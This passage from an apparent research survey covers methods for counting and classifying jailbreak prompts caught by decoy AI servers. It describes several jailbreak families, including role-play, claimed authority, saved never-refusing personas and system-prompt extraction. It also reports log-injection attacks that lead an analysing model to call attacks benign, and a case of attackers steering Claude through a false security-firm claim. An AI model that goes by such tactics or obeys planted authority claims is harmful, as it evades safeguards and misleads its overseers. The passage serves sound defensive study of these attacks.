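People who buy resold access may also be recorded. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reversed the usual trap by putting the bait in the prompts. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to AI services, each with its own fake secret, such as a key to an empty Amazon account. Each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it revealed where it had leaked (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The team found breaches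 at three providers and caught resellers logging prompts. Some resellers may therefore hold larger collections of jailbreaks than any decoy has gathered.

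## Sorting captured prompts and tracing how jailbreak tactics change

A decoy's log records individual requests, but researchers studying jailbreaks need to describe tactics and the people who use them. They must therefore decide which requests are copies, which are only probes, which belong to the same conversation, and what counts as a jailbreak. Depending on these decisions, the jailbreak share in Ollure's data can range from 0.03 percent to 33 percent.

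### Removing duplicates

An analyst can find exact copies by hashing each prompt, which gives identical texts the same short fingerprint. Ollure's main text-generation path received 52,978 prompts, of which 4,378 were distinct. Of those, 4,205 were near-copies, either sums or requests to reverse a token. Counting all the sums as one prompt and all the reversals as another reduces the total to 175.

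A hash changes completely when one character changes, so tracing an edited jailbreak also requires a similarity score. Hammouchi and Lenzini used both on the key-stealing script that InferD captured. Hashing the decoded scripts reduced 601 requests to two versions. Their similarity was 0.929, where 1 means identical, and the later version contained everything in the earlier one, so they clearly had a common origin. Both versions arrived with the same unusual User-Agent, but Hammouchi and Lenzini do not conclude that one operator sent them, since two people could have used the same tool.

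The dataset should keep the number of copies and senders for each template. Otherwise, a prompt that one script sent a thousand times looks the same as one that a thousand people chose.

### Separating probes from attempts

Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* sorts probes by what the sender wants to know. Roughly 60,000 requests from 235 addresses checked whether a server was running or which software version it used. Senders use other probes to find out which model is running or what it can do, and the probes of what it can do are hard to separate from jailbreaks. Zenity Labs counts a request for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as a capability probe, while Lenhard groups it with jailbreaks, and Elzer and colleagues group it with questions about the model and its host.

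Even the full text of a message can mislead. One of Lenhard's visitors asked a model to repeat its system prompt, including any keys. The visitor had written that system prompt and put a fake payment key in it, so this was probably a test of whether the model would leak secrets. A coder who saw only the question would record an attempted theft.

A jailbreak may also appear outside the user's message. The operator who connected OpenAI's Codex to one of Zenity Labs' decoys sent 18 requests whose user messages contained only test strings, such as a greeting. The persona that forbade ethical disclaimers was in a separate instructions field. A program that sorted only user messages would have classified all 18 as checks that the server was running. In Ollure's log, one sender tried to create a model whose template would add an instruction override to every later user's prompt. Analysts therefore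 need to read every text field, including those in requests that create models.

Lists of known malicious addresses don't solve this problem. Nine of the ten busiest addresses in Zenity Labs' scanning data already had warnings on VirusTotal, but the addresses of the three operators who brought their own agents had none. An analyst who kept only flagged addresses would keep the busiest scanners and lose the visitors with the most informative prompts.

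### Rebuilding conversations

Ollure's session rule, which relies on the IP address, the User-Agent and a 30-minute limit, can wrongly split or merge sessions. The thief that hrbrmstr tracked used 43 to 473 forged User-Agents in each run, so the rule could split a single run into hundreds of sessions. Nearly all of the 75,000 calls in Permiso's log came through one address, so the rule would merge many customers' conversations into a few very long sessions.

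The text of the requests is often a better way to link them. Chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so each request begins with the text of the one before it. An analyst can chain requests with matching histories and keep only the last, which contains all the earlier turns. If two requests share a history and then diverge, the user has probably gone back to try a different wording.

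This method works less well on Ollure's data because about 95 percent of its model requests went to a path that normally takes one prompt at a time, without a history. For those requests, the analyst has to rely on addresses and timing.

### How the definition changes the result

Elzer and colleagues used pattern matching and manual review to sort prompts into 13 categories. The categories mostly describe topics, so a forceful instruction override that asks for the system prompt is in the same category as a polite question about which model is running. Only the "toxic" category depends on whether the request is harmful.

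The table shows what happens to the jailbreak share as the definition widens. Each row includes the rows above it.

| What counts as a jailbreak | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Distinct prompts | Share of templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful content | 19 | 0.03% | 9 | 3% |
| Plus assistant personas | 48 | 0.09% | 17 | 6% |
| Plus requests for earlier messages | 186 | 0.33% | 20 | 7% |
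| Plus questions about the model and its host | 4,334 | 7.8% | 92 | 33% |

In the last column, all sums again count as one template and all reversals as another, which leaves about 277 templates on both text-generation paths. The table excludes the 172 requests for a model to impersonate a stronger one, because their prompts may already be in another category.

The last row is too broad, since many of its prompts contain no attempt to bypass anything. The first row is too narrow because it excludes overrides and personas when the request is harmless. The correct figure for jailbreak tactics is somewhere between the two, but the published categories are too coarse to determine it.

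A better scheme would record four things separately: what the sender asked for, which tactics they used, which field contained the text, and whether they seemed to be testing the model or using it. Other researchers could then apply their own definition to the same data. The scheme should allow several tactics per prompt, because jailbreaks often combine them.

Two people should also code the prompts independently. Elzer and colleagues do not report such a check, so there is no way to know how much their categories depend on who applied them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

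κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Simple percentages look too good when a category is rare. Suppose that two coders read 1,000 prompts, each marks 10 as jailbreaks, and they agree on only 5 of these. They agree on 990 prompts overall, or 99 percent. But two coders who each marked 1 percent at random would agree 98.02 percent of the time, so

κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

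which is mediocre. The coders should work on distinct prompts, since otherwise a single decision about a popular prompt counts many times.

### When a language model reads the log

Using a language model to sort a large log is risky because visitors wrote much of the text, and some of it is instructions to a model. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured this risk by adding instructions to synthetic security logs and asking GPT-4o mini to analyse them. Each test included 120 malicious entries.

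| Defence | False authority makes the model label an attack benign | Fake log structure makes a summary omit or play down an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags marking the fields as untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and a fixed output format | 33% | 38% |

Simply telling the model to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack benign. False authority, such as a note supposedly from a security administrator, worked much better. In the undefended summaries, the fake structure never produced an explicit "benign" label, so an automatic check for that word would have missed every success.

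GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and its exact rates will not apply to current ones. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs and carried out repairs, and found large differences between them. When told to act on the logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed none of the planted commands, while Llama 3.3 70B executed 86.2 percent. Attackers have also tried such methods outside the laboratory. Cloudflare reports in *Adversarial deception* (2026) that in March 2026 it found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems.

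Captured jailbreak prompts can also mislead the model an analyst uses to sort them, even if the senders don't know that model exists. A sender may write a prompt claiming that an operator has switched off all safeguards to fool the decoy, but the analyst's model processes it too. If such claims work better on that model than simple overrides do, it will misclassify more of them, and the study will underestimate how common these claims are. The error would distort the comparison between tactics as well as the total.

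Yáñez and Tobón, who designed HIVE-AI, put most of their work into defending its analysis pipeline against indirect prompt injection rather than into the decoy. Elzer and colleagues describe the pipeline as a hardened system in which language models hunt for threats in several stages. The designers used the 20-day deployment to validate the defence.

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a system in which a model sees a sample of log lines and writes code to search the rest. Most of the captured text therefore never reaches the model. The code runs without outbound network access, so a malicious line cannot make it send data elsewhere. For less trusted logs, the paper suggests removing suspicious text from the sample, having a person review the code and comparing the results of several runs.

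Researchers can measure the remaining error by mixing in prompts with known labels from every jailbreak family. They can also often avoid using a model and sort the prompts by hand. After duplicates are removed, Ollure's log has so few templates that a person could read them all in a day. A model is more useful for a log like Permiso's, which contains long conversations.

### The families that decoys have captured

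Published examples of captured prompts fall into six overlapping families. Few teams report counts, and the counts below come from different decoys, so they can't be used to rank the families.

| Family | How it works | Captured by | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | Presents forbidden content as fiction | Permiso | One service, which made most of the 75,000 calls |
| Claimed authority | Asserts that someone has authorised the task or disabled the safeguards | Lenhard, Zenity Labs | 18 requests from the Codex operator; no totals |
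| Another language | Gives an override, or asks for the answer, in another language | Elzer and colleagues, Lenhard | Not published |
| Saved persona | Stores instructions as a new model, so they apply to every later prompt | Lenhard, Elzer and colleagues | At most 121 requests from 16 addresses in Ollure's log |
| Request for hidden text | Asks for the system prompt or earlier messages | Elzer and colleagues, Lenhard | At most 4,286 prompts in Ollure's log |
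| Tool misuse | Tries to make the model read files, contact machines or run attack software | Elzer and colleagues, Zenity Labs, Sekoia | No totals |

The two "at most" figures are upper limits because they include harmless requests, such as creating an ordinary model or asking for the model's name.

The Codex operator's persona prompt combined several tactics. Besides a claim of legal authority, it used neutral names for forbidden activities, such as "Control-Flow Alteration" for a login bypass. It also included a warning that a refusal would leave a dangerous gap in a company's security, and a note in Chinese that the target was a practice machine in a hacking contest. A coder who could choose only one label would leave most of these tactics unrecorded.

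The language a prompt is written in is, by itself, weak evidence of a jailbreak. Elzer and colleagues interpret overrides in languages other than English as attempts to evade filters, but Ollure received prompts in at least eight languages, and many senders were probably using their own language. One override in French asked only for the link to a well-known prank video. Asking a model to translate its system prompt is more suspicious, because a filter that checks for an exact copy of the prompt would miss the translation.

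Tool requests are similarly mixed. Some visitors offered Ollure's imaginary model a tool for writing files, and others offered one that reports the weather, a common example in programming tutorials. The second group may only have been checking whether the model could use tools.

### Have tactics moved away from clever wording?

One could conclude from the 2024 and 2026 captures that attackers no longer try to persuade models and instead look for access to ones that already comply. In 2024, Permiso recorded a role-play service that relied on jailbreak templates. In 2026, visitors to decoys tried to download abliterated models, save personas that never refuse and use exposed servers for free.

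Stolen access is not new, however. Permiso first saw thieves use a client's Bedrock models in February 2024, and the role-play service in Permiso's log depended on both a stolen key and clever wording.

The kind of decoy also changed between the two years.

| | Key to a commercial model | Imitation of a self-hosted server |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Role-play templates, with real replies | No comparable capture |
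| 2026 | Mostly thefts and brief tests, with little published prompt text | Probes, downloads of abliterated models, saved personas and a few jailbreaks |

The comparison is between the top left and bottom right of the table, which differ in both year and decoy. Visitors in 2024 could not replace the model behind Permiso's key, while visitors to Ollure apparently could, so we would expect different results even if attackers had not changed.

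Hammouchi and Lenzini warn of the same problem in their data. Visitors to InferD mostly requested models small enough for home hardware, including versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. The researchers attribute this partly to InferD posing as an Ollama server, since tools that look for such servers already expect small models.

Visitors' preference for models without refusals is also less clear than the download requests suggest. They sent Ollure 9,621 prompts that named a cloud model, 17 percent of the total, and only 165 that named an abliterated one. Some of these prompts may have come from scripts that work through lists of names.

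People were still using elaborate wording in 2026. The Codex operator sent the persona to a decoy imitating LiteLLM, which usually forwards requests to commercial models. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people write jailbreaks when they expect the model to refuse. Saved personas also depend on wording.

There may still have been a real shift towards abliterated models and stolen access, but these decoys cannot show whether the same people have moved from one method to the other.

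### A study that could detect a change

A repeated study would need two kinds of decoy in every round, a key that leads to a commercial model and an open server that appears to let visitors install their own model. Each decoy should keep the same placement, permissions and style of reply across rounds. The open servers should run a live model, at least for some visitors, so that differences in replies don't add another confound. The study would also need several copies of each decoy, because 65 percent of the addresses that contacted Ollure visited only one of its four decoys.

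If the decoys stay fixed, a model that looks attractive in 2026 will look old in 2028 and may attract different visitors. The study could keep one group of decoys unchanged and update another so that it always advertises a recent model of about the same rank. If tactics change in the same way in both groups, the advertised model's age is unlikely to be the cause.

Visitors may also get better at recognising the decoys, as a scanner did during the Raspberry Pi experiment that Kaspersky describes. A fall in jailbreaks might therefore mean only that more visitors left before sending one. Researchers should record how many visitors leave after a test question and check in each round how easily an AI agent identifies the decoys.

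The same coders should label prompts from all rounds together, without seeing the dates, and count senders rather than requests. If half of the senders in the first round use a persona, researchers would need about 93 senders per round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Lenhard's 14 decoys recorded 32 addresses that sent jailbreaks or extraction attempts in four weeks, so a similar network would need about twelve weeks per round, or longer if some operators used several addresses.

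### Comparison with public collections and provider reports

Because the templates in Permiso's log were public, the decoy recorded how one service used known jailbreaks and may have captured no new ones. A researcher who wants to find new tactics should look up when each captured template first appeared in public and use the similarity score to catch edited copies.

Older public prompt collections are not enough to determine how jailbreak tactics change. For example, the prompts in the dataset that Piet and colleagues published in 2025 date from 2023, before any of these captures.

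Anthropic's November 2025 report, cited by Zenity Labs, offers better evidence from the years between. It describes a hacking campaign that attackers ran largely through Anthropic's Claude model. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Decoys captured the same claim of authority in 2026, but these attackers used it on a commercial model that they could not replace. This is one case that Anthropic chose to publish, so it cannot show how common the tactic was, but at least one capable group still relied on wording in 2025.

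## How far decoy data represent jailbreaking at large

Most people who try to get around a model's safeguards probably do so in their own account on a commercial chatbot, where an outside decoy can't record them. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, of whom 36 percent used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 906 weekly users in the final sample, 231 said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, which would be about 9 percent of all UK adults. By comparison, Lenhard's 14 decoys were open worldwide for four weeks and received jailbreaks or extraction attempts from 32 addresses.

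The survey relies on self-reports and uses a broad definition. One respondent kept trying because the chatbot had misread a harmless request, and another wanted help with a gory scene in a book. But if only one in a hundred of the people who fit that definition wrote something a researcher would call a jailbreak, that would still be roughly 50,000 people in one country.

Their motives also differ from those of most visitors to decoys. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common. Someone with these motives can use the chatbot they already have, and 93 percent of the weekly users had ChatGPT.

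### From everyone who jailbreaks to the people in the log

A decoy study counts a jailbreak only if its sender looks for an open server or a leaked key, finds the decoy, believes it is real and keeps sending prompts, and a coder then labels the prompt correctly. Some jailbreaks are lost at every step, and those lost are not a random sample.

| Step | What the study loses | Likely effect on the data |
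|---|---|---|
| Looking for an open server or leaked key | Users of ordinary accounts, and people who run their own models | Too few playful or curious jailbreaks, and too many visitors who want free computing power |
| Finding this decoy | People who search other networks or for other products | Too much broad, automated scanning; the effect on jailbreaks is unknown |
| Believing in it | Visitors who test the replies and leave | Too few skilled attackers |
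| Keeping talking | Visitors who get an irrelevant reply | Too few jailbreaks that develop over several turns |
| Correct coding | Jailbreaks in unusual languages or in fields the coder did not read | Too few subtle jailbreaks, but too many jailbreaks overall if coders include ordinary probes |

The losses at each step multiply, so they can greatly distort the results even if no single step is very selective. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a decoy receives equal numbers of crude and skilled attackers. If 90 percent of the crude attackers believe it is real, 80 percent of those keep talking and coders recognise 95 percent of their jailbreaks, 68 percent of the crude attackers end up in the results. If the figures for skilled attackers are 40, 50 and 70 percent, only 14 percent do. The study would then report nearly five crude attackers for every skilled one.

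Some designs avoid part of the problem. Diversion starts with a company's real customers, who don't have to look for anything. Permiso's leaked key also reached some ordinary users, because a role-play service used the key on its customers' behalf.

### Differences between decoys

The four Ollure decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran side by side received very different amounts of traffic.

| Decoy | Requests | Addresses | Requests per address |
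|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, low-interaction | 156,169 | 1,411 | 111 |
| Cloud, medium-interaction | 67,119 | 1,423 | 47 |
| University, low-interaction | 47,134 | 717 | 66 |
| University, medium-interaction | 20,465 | 866 | 24 |

The busiest decoy received 7.6 times as many requests as the quietest. At each interaction level, the cloud decoy received 3.3 times as many requests as the university one. At each location, the low-interaction decoy received 2.3 times as many as the medium-interaction one. These consistent ratios suggest that location and interaction level each have a stable effect, but they do not establish it.

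However, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single low-interaction decoy. This must have been the cloud decoy, because the university one received fewer requests than that in total. Without this address, the cloud decoy's total falls to 92,479, and the two ratios that involve it fall from 3.3 to 2.0 and from 2.3 to 1.4, so the regularity was a coincidence.

Download requests were even more concentrated, with the medium-interaction cloud decoy receiving 3,593 of the 3,832 (94 percent). The other three decoys received 239, so at least 262 of the 501 requests for abliterated models went to the medium-interaction cloud decoy. A team that ran only those three would have found much less evidence that visitors want models without refusals.

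With only one decoy for each combination, a study can't separate the effect of the design from chance differences in the traffic each address receives. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) compared identical honeypots in the same region of the same cloud and found that these differences matter a good deal. At one site in Singapore, one of four honeypots received traffic from about a thousand times as many addresses in a particular network as the others did. In a block of 256 honeypots, thousands of machines from one botnet (a network of hijacked computers) attacked a single address.

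An address's history also affects how much traffic a honeypot receives. Izhikevich and colleagues blocked the search engines Shodan and Censys from some honeypots and let them list others. Web honeypots on addresses that the engines had listed in the past received 17 times as much traffic as the unlisted ones, and 7.3 times as much malicious traffic. But scanners from three networks avoided every web honeypot that Censys listed at the time.

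Studies disagree about how much the choice of cloud provider matters. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) placed 336 machines with five providers in April 2025 to record incoming traffic without replying. They measured the overlap between two sites by dividing the number of source addresses that contacted both by the number that contacted either. The overlap averaged 0.35 for two regions of the same provider and 0.29 for two providers in the same region. Google's Frankfurt site overlapped more with Google's Tel Aviv site (0.49) than with Microsoft's Frankfurt site (0.25).

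Izhikevich and colleagues, by contrast, found few differences between clouds in the same area. They compared only the three networks that sent the most traffic, while Kempen and colleagues compared all source addresses. The largest scanners probably visit every cloud, and smaller ones are more selective. Jailbreakers are a tiny minority of visitors, so Kempen and colleagues' comparison is the better guide for a jailbreak study, and it supports using several providers.

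The overlap between Ollure's decoys gives a rough idea of how many visitors the study missed. About 65 percent of addresses contacted only one decoy and 8 percent contacted all four. Together with the totals above, this implies that 1,826 addresses contacted one decoy, 541 two, 195 three and 231 all four. Ecologists use a formula by Anne Chao to estimate how many species a survey has missed from the numbers seen at one site and at two. With four sites, it gives

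(3/4) × 1,826² / (2 × 541) ≈ 2,300

So at least another 2,300 addresses were probably contacting servers like these without reaching any of the four decoys. Ollure would then have recorded at most 55 percent of all addresses contacting such servers. The estimate of 2,300 is too high if many operators changed addresses between visits, because each new address looks like a separate visitor that found only one decoy.

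### Requests, sessions, addresses and campaigns

The choice of unit can reverse a result. Ollure's low-interaction version received 2.3 times as many requests as the medium-interaction one, but the two attracted nearly the same number of addresses (1,799 and 1,859). The median visitor sent slightly more requests to the medium-interaction version, three instead of two.

GreyNoise's results show an even larger reversal. The firm described two campaigns against its Ollama decoys, one that tried to make servers connect to outside addresses and another that checked which models were available.

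| Unit | Connection campaign | Model-checking campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | At most 10,934 (12%) | 80,469 (88%) |
| Addresses | 62 (97%) | 2 (3%) |
| Campaigns | 1 | 1 |

The main finding would be about people looking for models if counted by session and about forced connections if counted by address, and both would be accurate.

Repetitive scripts inflate request counts, and session counts depend on the time limit used to separate sessions. Under Ollure's 30-minute rule, a script that calls every 31 minutes for 84 days produces about 3,900 sessions, while one that calls every 29 minutes produces a single session.

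Counting addresses can overstate or understate the number of people sending requests. In *Finding Signal in the Noise*, Bodolay (2026) found 34 addresses that sent a honeypot identical requests on the same days, with gaps of up to two weeks in between, and concluded that one automated toolkit was rotating through them. In Permiso's log, by contrast, one address represented all of a service's customers.

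Counting campaigns comes closest to counting operators, but an analyst has to decide which requests belong to the same campaign. GreyNoise grouped 62 addresses across 27 countries because 99 percent of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint. But two unrelated operators using the same free tool could also share a fingerprint.

Whether researchers count attacks or targets also affects how complete a decoy's data appear. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) compares traffic-flooding attacks visible at an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, with those recorded by a worldwide honeypot network. The honeypots recorded 8 percent of the attacks but 33 percent of the attacked addresses. A target attacked repeatedly has several chances to appear in the honeypots' data.

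The safest practice is to report results in several units and repeat each calculation without the busiest sender. If removing one address changes the jailbreak share much, the share reflects that address more than attackers in general.

### Researchers in the data

Many visitors to a decoy are themselves studying the internet. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that a substantial share of InferD's sources belonged to known scanning services. GreyNoise thinks the 62 addresses in the connection campaign probably belonged to security researchers or bug bounty hunters. These visitors confirmed their results with a public testing tool, and most of the outside web addresses that visitors tried to make Ollure contact pointed to the same tool.

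Analysts can remove the large scanning services from decoy data by checking who owns an address or by using published lists. Smaller research projects are harder to identify. According to Izhikevich and colleagues, GreyNoise, a company that identifies scanners, could not determine the intent of 78 percent of the scanning addresses it encountered in 2022.

Izhikevich and colleagues classify visitors by behaviour, calling a visitor an attacker if it tries to log in, bypass authentication or change the state of the service. This works well for login servers but badly for open model servers. A request for a drug recipe would count as harmless because it changes nothing on the server, while an attempt to download an ordinary model onto the server would count as an attack. A jailbreak study needs a rule based on the text of the prompt.

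Research traffic can bias a jailbreak rate in both directions. Research scanners that never send a prompt make jailbreaks look rarer by enlarging the total. If half of Lenhard's 11,312 addresses were such scanners, removing them would double the share of addresses that sent jailbreaks or extraction attempts from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Researchers who test whether exposed models have safeguards make jailbreaks look more common, because their prompts can be identical to an attacker's. Limiting the total to addresses that sent prompts removes most of the first error but not the second.

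### What a zero means

InferD recorded 2,342 source addresses, and none of them used a bait credential. A standard rule for such results is that if something happens to none of n independent cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n. The rule follows from the probability of seeing no events at all. If each case has probability p, that probability is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. For InferD, the upper limit would be 3/2,342, or 0.13 percent. One might conclude that at most about one visitor in 800 abuses stolen keys.

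That conclusion would be meaningless, because nobody had put the keys into circulation and visitors can't use a key they never obtained. The right n is the number of visitors who had a bait key. As far as anyone knows, that was zero, so the result sets no limit. If 200 visitors had demonstrably taken a key and none had used it, the limit would be 3/200, or 1.5 percent. When hrbrmstr left bait credentials where thieves could find them, a thief did test some.

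InferD puts a unique marker in some of its replies to anyone who uses a bait key. If the marker appears in a later request, a model has probably processed the reply. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that no marker came back, but InferD had never sent one because nobody had used a key.

Other zero counts have different causes. Hammouchi and Lenzini say InferD may have recorded no multi-step agent sessions both because such agents are rare and because its replies were canned. Activity can also seem absent because it was not recorded. InferD flagged attempts to run code on its imitation of Jupyter but did not save the code, so nobody could examine it later.

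A count of zero can sometimes show that a behavior is rare. None of the 2,793 addresses used Ollure's function for copying models, though it was open to all of them throughout the study. If the addresses were independent, fewer than about 0.11 percent of similar visitors would use it.

Decoys therefore set a lower limit on skilled activity. Three operators connected their own agents to Zenity Labs' decoys in the spring of 2026, so at least three people or groups were doing this, unless one of them was a researcher or the same operator appeared twice. The true number could be much higher, because others may have recognised the decoys or never found them.

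This reasoning applies to counts but not to percentages. Crude attackers drop out of the data too, so the proportion of skilled attackers in a log could be too high or too low. It is probably too low, because skilled attackers have more ways to recognise a decoy, but a study can't show this from its own log.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest improvement is to run more decoys. Izhikevich and colleagues recommend running several at each site and using statistical tests to compare sites. This need not be expensive. Kempen and colleagues paid about $1,421 for 336 small machines over 18 days, and estimate that 200 machines would have found 74 percent of the same sources. A decoy with canned replies should cost little more to run than one of these machines, but a live model would make it more expensive. Adding decoys would still record only people who look for exposed servers.

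Varying what the decoys imitate attracts a wider range of visitors. A mixture of open servers, gateways and commercial keys would also show how much a decoy's disguise affects what visitors ask for. But the team should keep the results for each kind of decoy separate. If jailbreaks made up 1 percent of prompts at one kind and 20 percent at another, the average would depend on how many of each the team had chosen to run.

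Researchers can answer a narrower question, whether the type of reply affects how often visitors attempt a jailbreak, by assigning each new visitor at random to canned replies or a live model and keeping them in that group. Any large difference between the groups then comes from the replies, not from the decoy's location. If 5 percent of prompt senders attempted a jailbreak in one group and 10 percent in the other, researchers would need about 430 senders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Lenhard's network recorded about 660 senders in four weeks, so a similar one would need a little over five weeks. An operator who changes address could end up in both groups, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

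If nobody uses the bait credentials, researchers can make that result meaningful by having put a different key in each hiding place and recorded every visitor who took one. They then know how many people could have used a key and where each key was found. They still learn little about other jailbreakers, and some thieves avoid keys whose accounts have logging turned on.

Researchers can also publish their categories, unit of counting and rules for excluding scanners before they see the data. Otherwise, they can choose a definition after seeing the result it gives, and in Ollure's data that choice greatly changes the jailbreak share. Fixed categories will not fit every new tactic, so the published plan should include a separate category for the others, which the team reports as exploratory.

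None of these remedies shows how decoy data compare with jailbreaking on commercial services, because that comparison requires the providers' own data. In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison for traffic-flooding attacks. They combined the targets that two honeypot systems and two networks of unused addresses had recorded over four and a half years, and sent the list to two security companies, which checked it against their private records and returned the results.

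The four academic sources together had recorded 23 percent of the targets in the sample that one company, Netscout, used for the comparison, and 33 percent of the targets from the other company, Akamai. The academic sources also differed from one another, and only 0.55 percent of their combined targets appeared in all four. Even the two honeypot systems, which detect the same kind of attack, showed opposite trends in 2023.

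A jailbreak study could do something similar. The researchers would send their captured templates to a model provider, which would report how many accounts had used each one and when it first appeared. The provider could also report what share of the jailbreaks it had detected matched those templates. Matching edited copies would require a similarity score, and the comparison would not reveal tactics that both the researchers and the provider had missed.

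The researchers would also depend on what the provider chose to report. Hiesgen and colleagues reviewed 24 industry reports on traffic-flooding attacks and found that some used figures chosen to persuade readers that attacks were increasing. Agreeing with the provider on the calculations beforehand would reduce this risk.

Public collections of chatbot conversations are easier to get, but they have their own selection problems. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) uses several, including two from hacking conferences and one from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to post their wildest ChatGPT conversations. The researchers checked some conversations from these three collections by hand, and most were not jailbreak attempts. Many were general questions or tests of what the system could do, much like the probes that fill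 decoy logs. The study also identifies jailbreaks by how toxic the text is, so it would miss an override that asks for something harmless.

### A checklist for reading a published claim

- Who could have reached the decoy? Results from an open server describe visitors to open servers, even if the headline refers to "attackers".
- Could a jailbreak have succeeded? With canned replies, the log can show first attempts but not whether they would have worked.
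- How many decoys were there for each condition? If there was only one, a difference between conditions may be due to its address.
- What is the unit? Look for counts of both requests and addresses, and check whether the result survives without the busiest sender.
- What is the percentage a percentage of? A share of all requests will be much smaller than a share of prompts.
- How did the team deal with research scanners? Removing known services is a minimum, and many of the remaining visitors may still be researchers.
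- What counted as a jailbreak, and when did the team decide? The report should give examples from each category and say whether two people coded the prompts independently.
- If the result is zero, how many visitors had the opportunity? The number of addresses in the log is often the wrong answer.
- If the claim is about a trend, did the decoys stay the same? A new disguise, location or style of reply can change who visits and what they send.
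- Has anyone compared the results with data from a model provider? Without such a comparison, the study can show that a tactic is in use but not how common it is among all jailbreakers.

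## Consent, deception and the bystanders whose conversations are recorded

Running more decoys improves a study's data but also records more people who never agreed to take part. A decoy works only if visitors believe it is real, so researchers can't ask for consent first. Most teams consider this acceptable because they expect visitors to be scanning the internet or breaking into systems, though some of the people they have recorded were probably doing neither.

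### The argument that consent is unnecessary

Hammouchi and Lenzini make the clearest case for recording without consent. They describe a prevailing view that researchers may use passive decoys if they don't attack third parties, don't entrap people who would not otherwise act, and don't let the decoy relay attacks. InferD meets these conditions by design, since it scripts every reply and blocks outbound traffic. They conclude that the deception harms no one who isn't already running automated scans or accessing systems without authorisation.

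This argument does not depend on attackers having forfeited their rights, because a decoy that harms nobody does not harm them either. Most visits also reveal little about a person, because a script's request for a list of models contains no private conversation.

The works that Hammouchi and Lenzini cite support their position less than they suggest. For the prevailing view, they cite two publications on privacy and legal questions about honeypots. For the claim that consent is unnecessary, they cite *Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers* (2016) by Craig Partridge and Mark Allman. Partridge and Allman ask researchers to explain in their papers what harm their data collection could cause and what the data could reveal about individuals, and they do not exempt passive methods. Hammouchi and Lenzini answer the question about harm well, but they say little about what the data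 could reveal, apart from a rule against disclosing visitors' addresses.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is more demanding. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing benefits against harms), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Respect for persons covers people a study affects but does not target. A team therefore has to consider everyone whose words might reach the decoy, not only the attackers it wants to study.

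US rules on human-subjects research allow an ethics board to waive consent. The main conditions are that the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards, but those running a decoy usually have no way to contact the person behind an IP address. A study whose decoy gives canned replies and records mostly automated scripts would probably qualify for a waiver. The case is weaker if the log contains private conversations, because the risk may no longer be minimal.

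### Customers and developers in the log

The clearest bystanders are the customers of the role-play service in Permiso's log. They may not have known that the service ran on a stolen key. Permiso recorded their sexual fantasies along with the models' replies, and gave Anthropic and Amazon the full logs from the busy period.

Permiso saw the service's address but not its customers' addresses, so it could have identified the customers only from what they typed. The study also had benefits, including Anthropic's work on fixes for the jailbreaks. Chub AI removed a category of 3,006 characters, many of them associated with child sexual exploitation, after Permiso had privately contacted some of the affected parties, though Permiso does not show that its disclosure caused the removal. But Anthropic probably needed the jailbreak templates much more than the customers' conversations.

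A more recent case involves a software developer, or at least someone using a developer's tools. On 31 August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, published a diary entry about a decoy Ollama server that advertised a few ordinary local models. Ullrich (2026) explains in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* that strangers began asking the decoy for models it did not offer. Somebody had "apparently" found the server and advertised it to clients as a much better model.

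The decoy then received a genuine coding session. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, which summarizes the diary entry under the same title, the session included the conversation so far, output from the sender's file system, the folders in use and a list of the tools the agent could run. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes the relisting as established fact, but Ullrich presents it as an inference. The inference is reasonable because a scanner working through a list of model names would also request missing models, but would be unlikely to send somebody's real work.

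Whether the sender was innocent depends on what they believed. Ullrich compares using such a server to downloading a hacked game, which suggests that the sender should have been suspicious. Still, accepting a dubious offer of free access is different from scanning for servers or breaking into one. A coding session can also contain an employer's code or a colleague's messages, and neither the employer nor the colleague would have accepted any offer.

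This case weakens a common ethical safeguard, which is to avoid advertising the decoy to legitimate users. Elzer and colleagues defend Ollure partly on these grounds, but a reseller can advertise a decoy without telling its owner, and Ollure may itself have been resold in this way.

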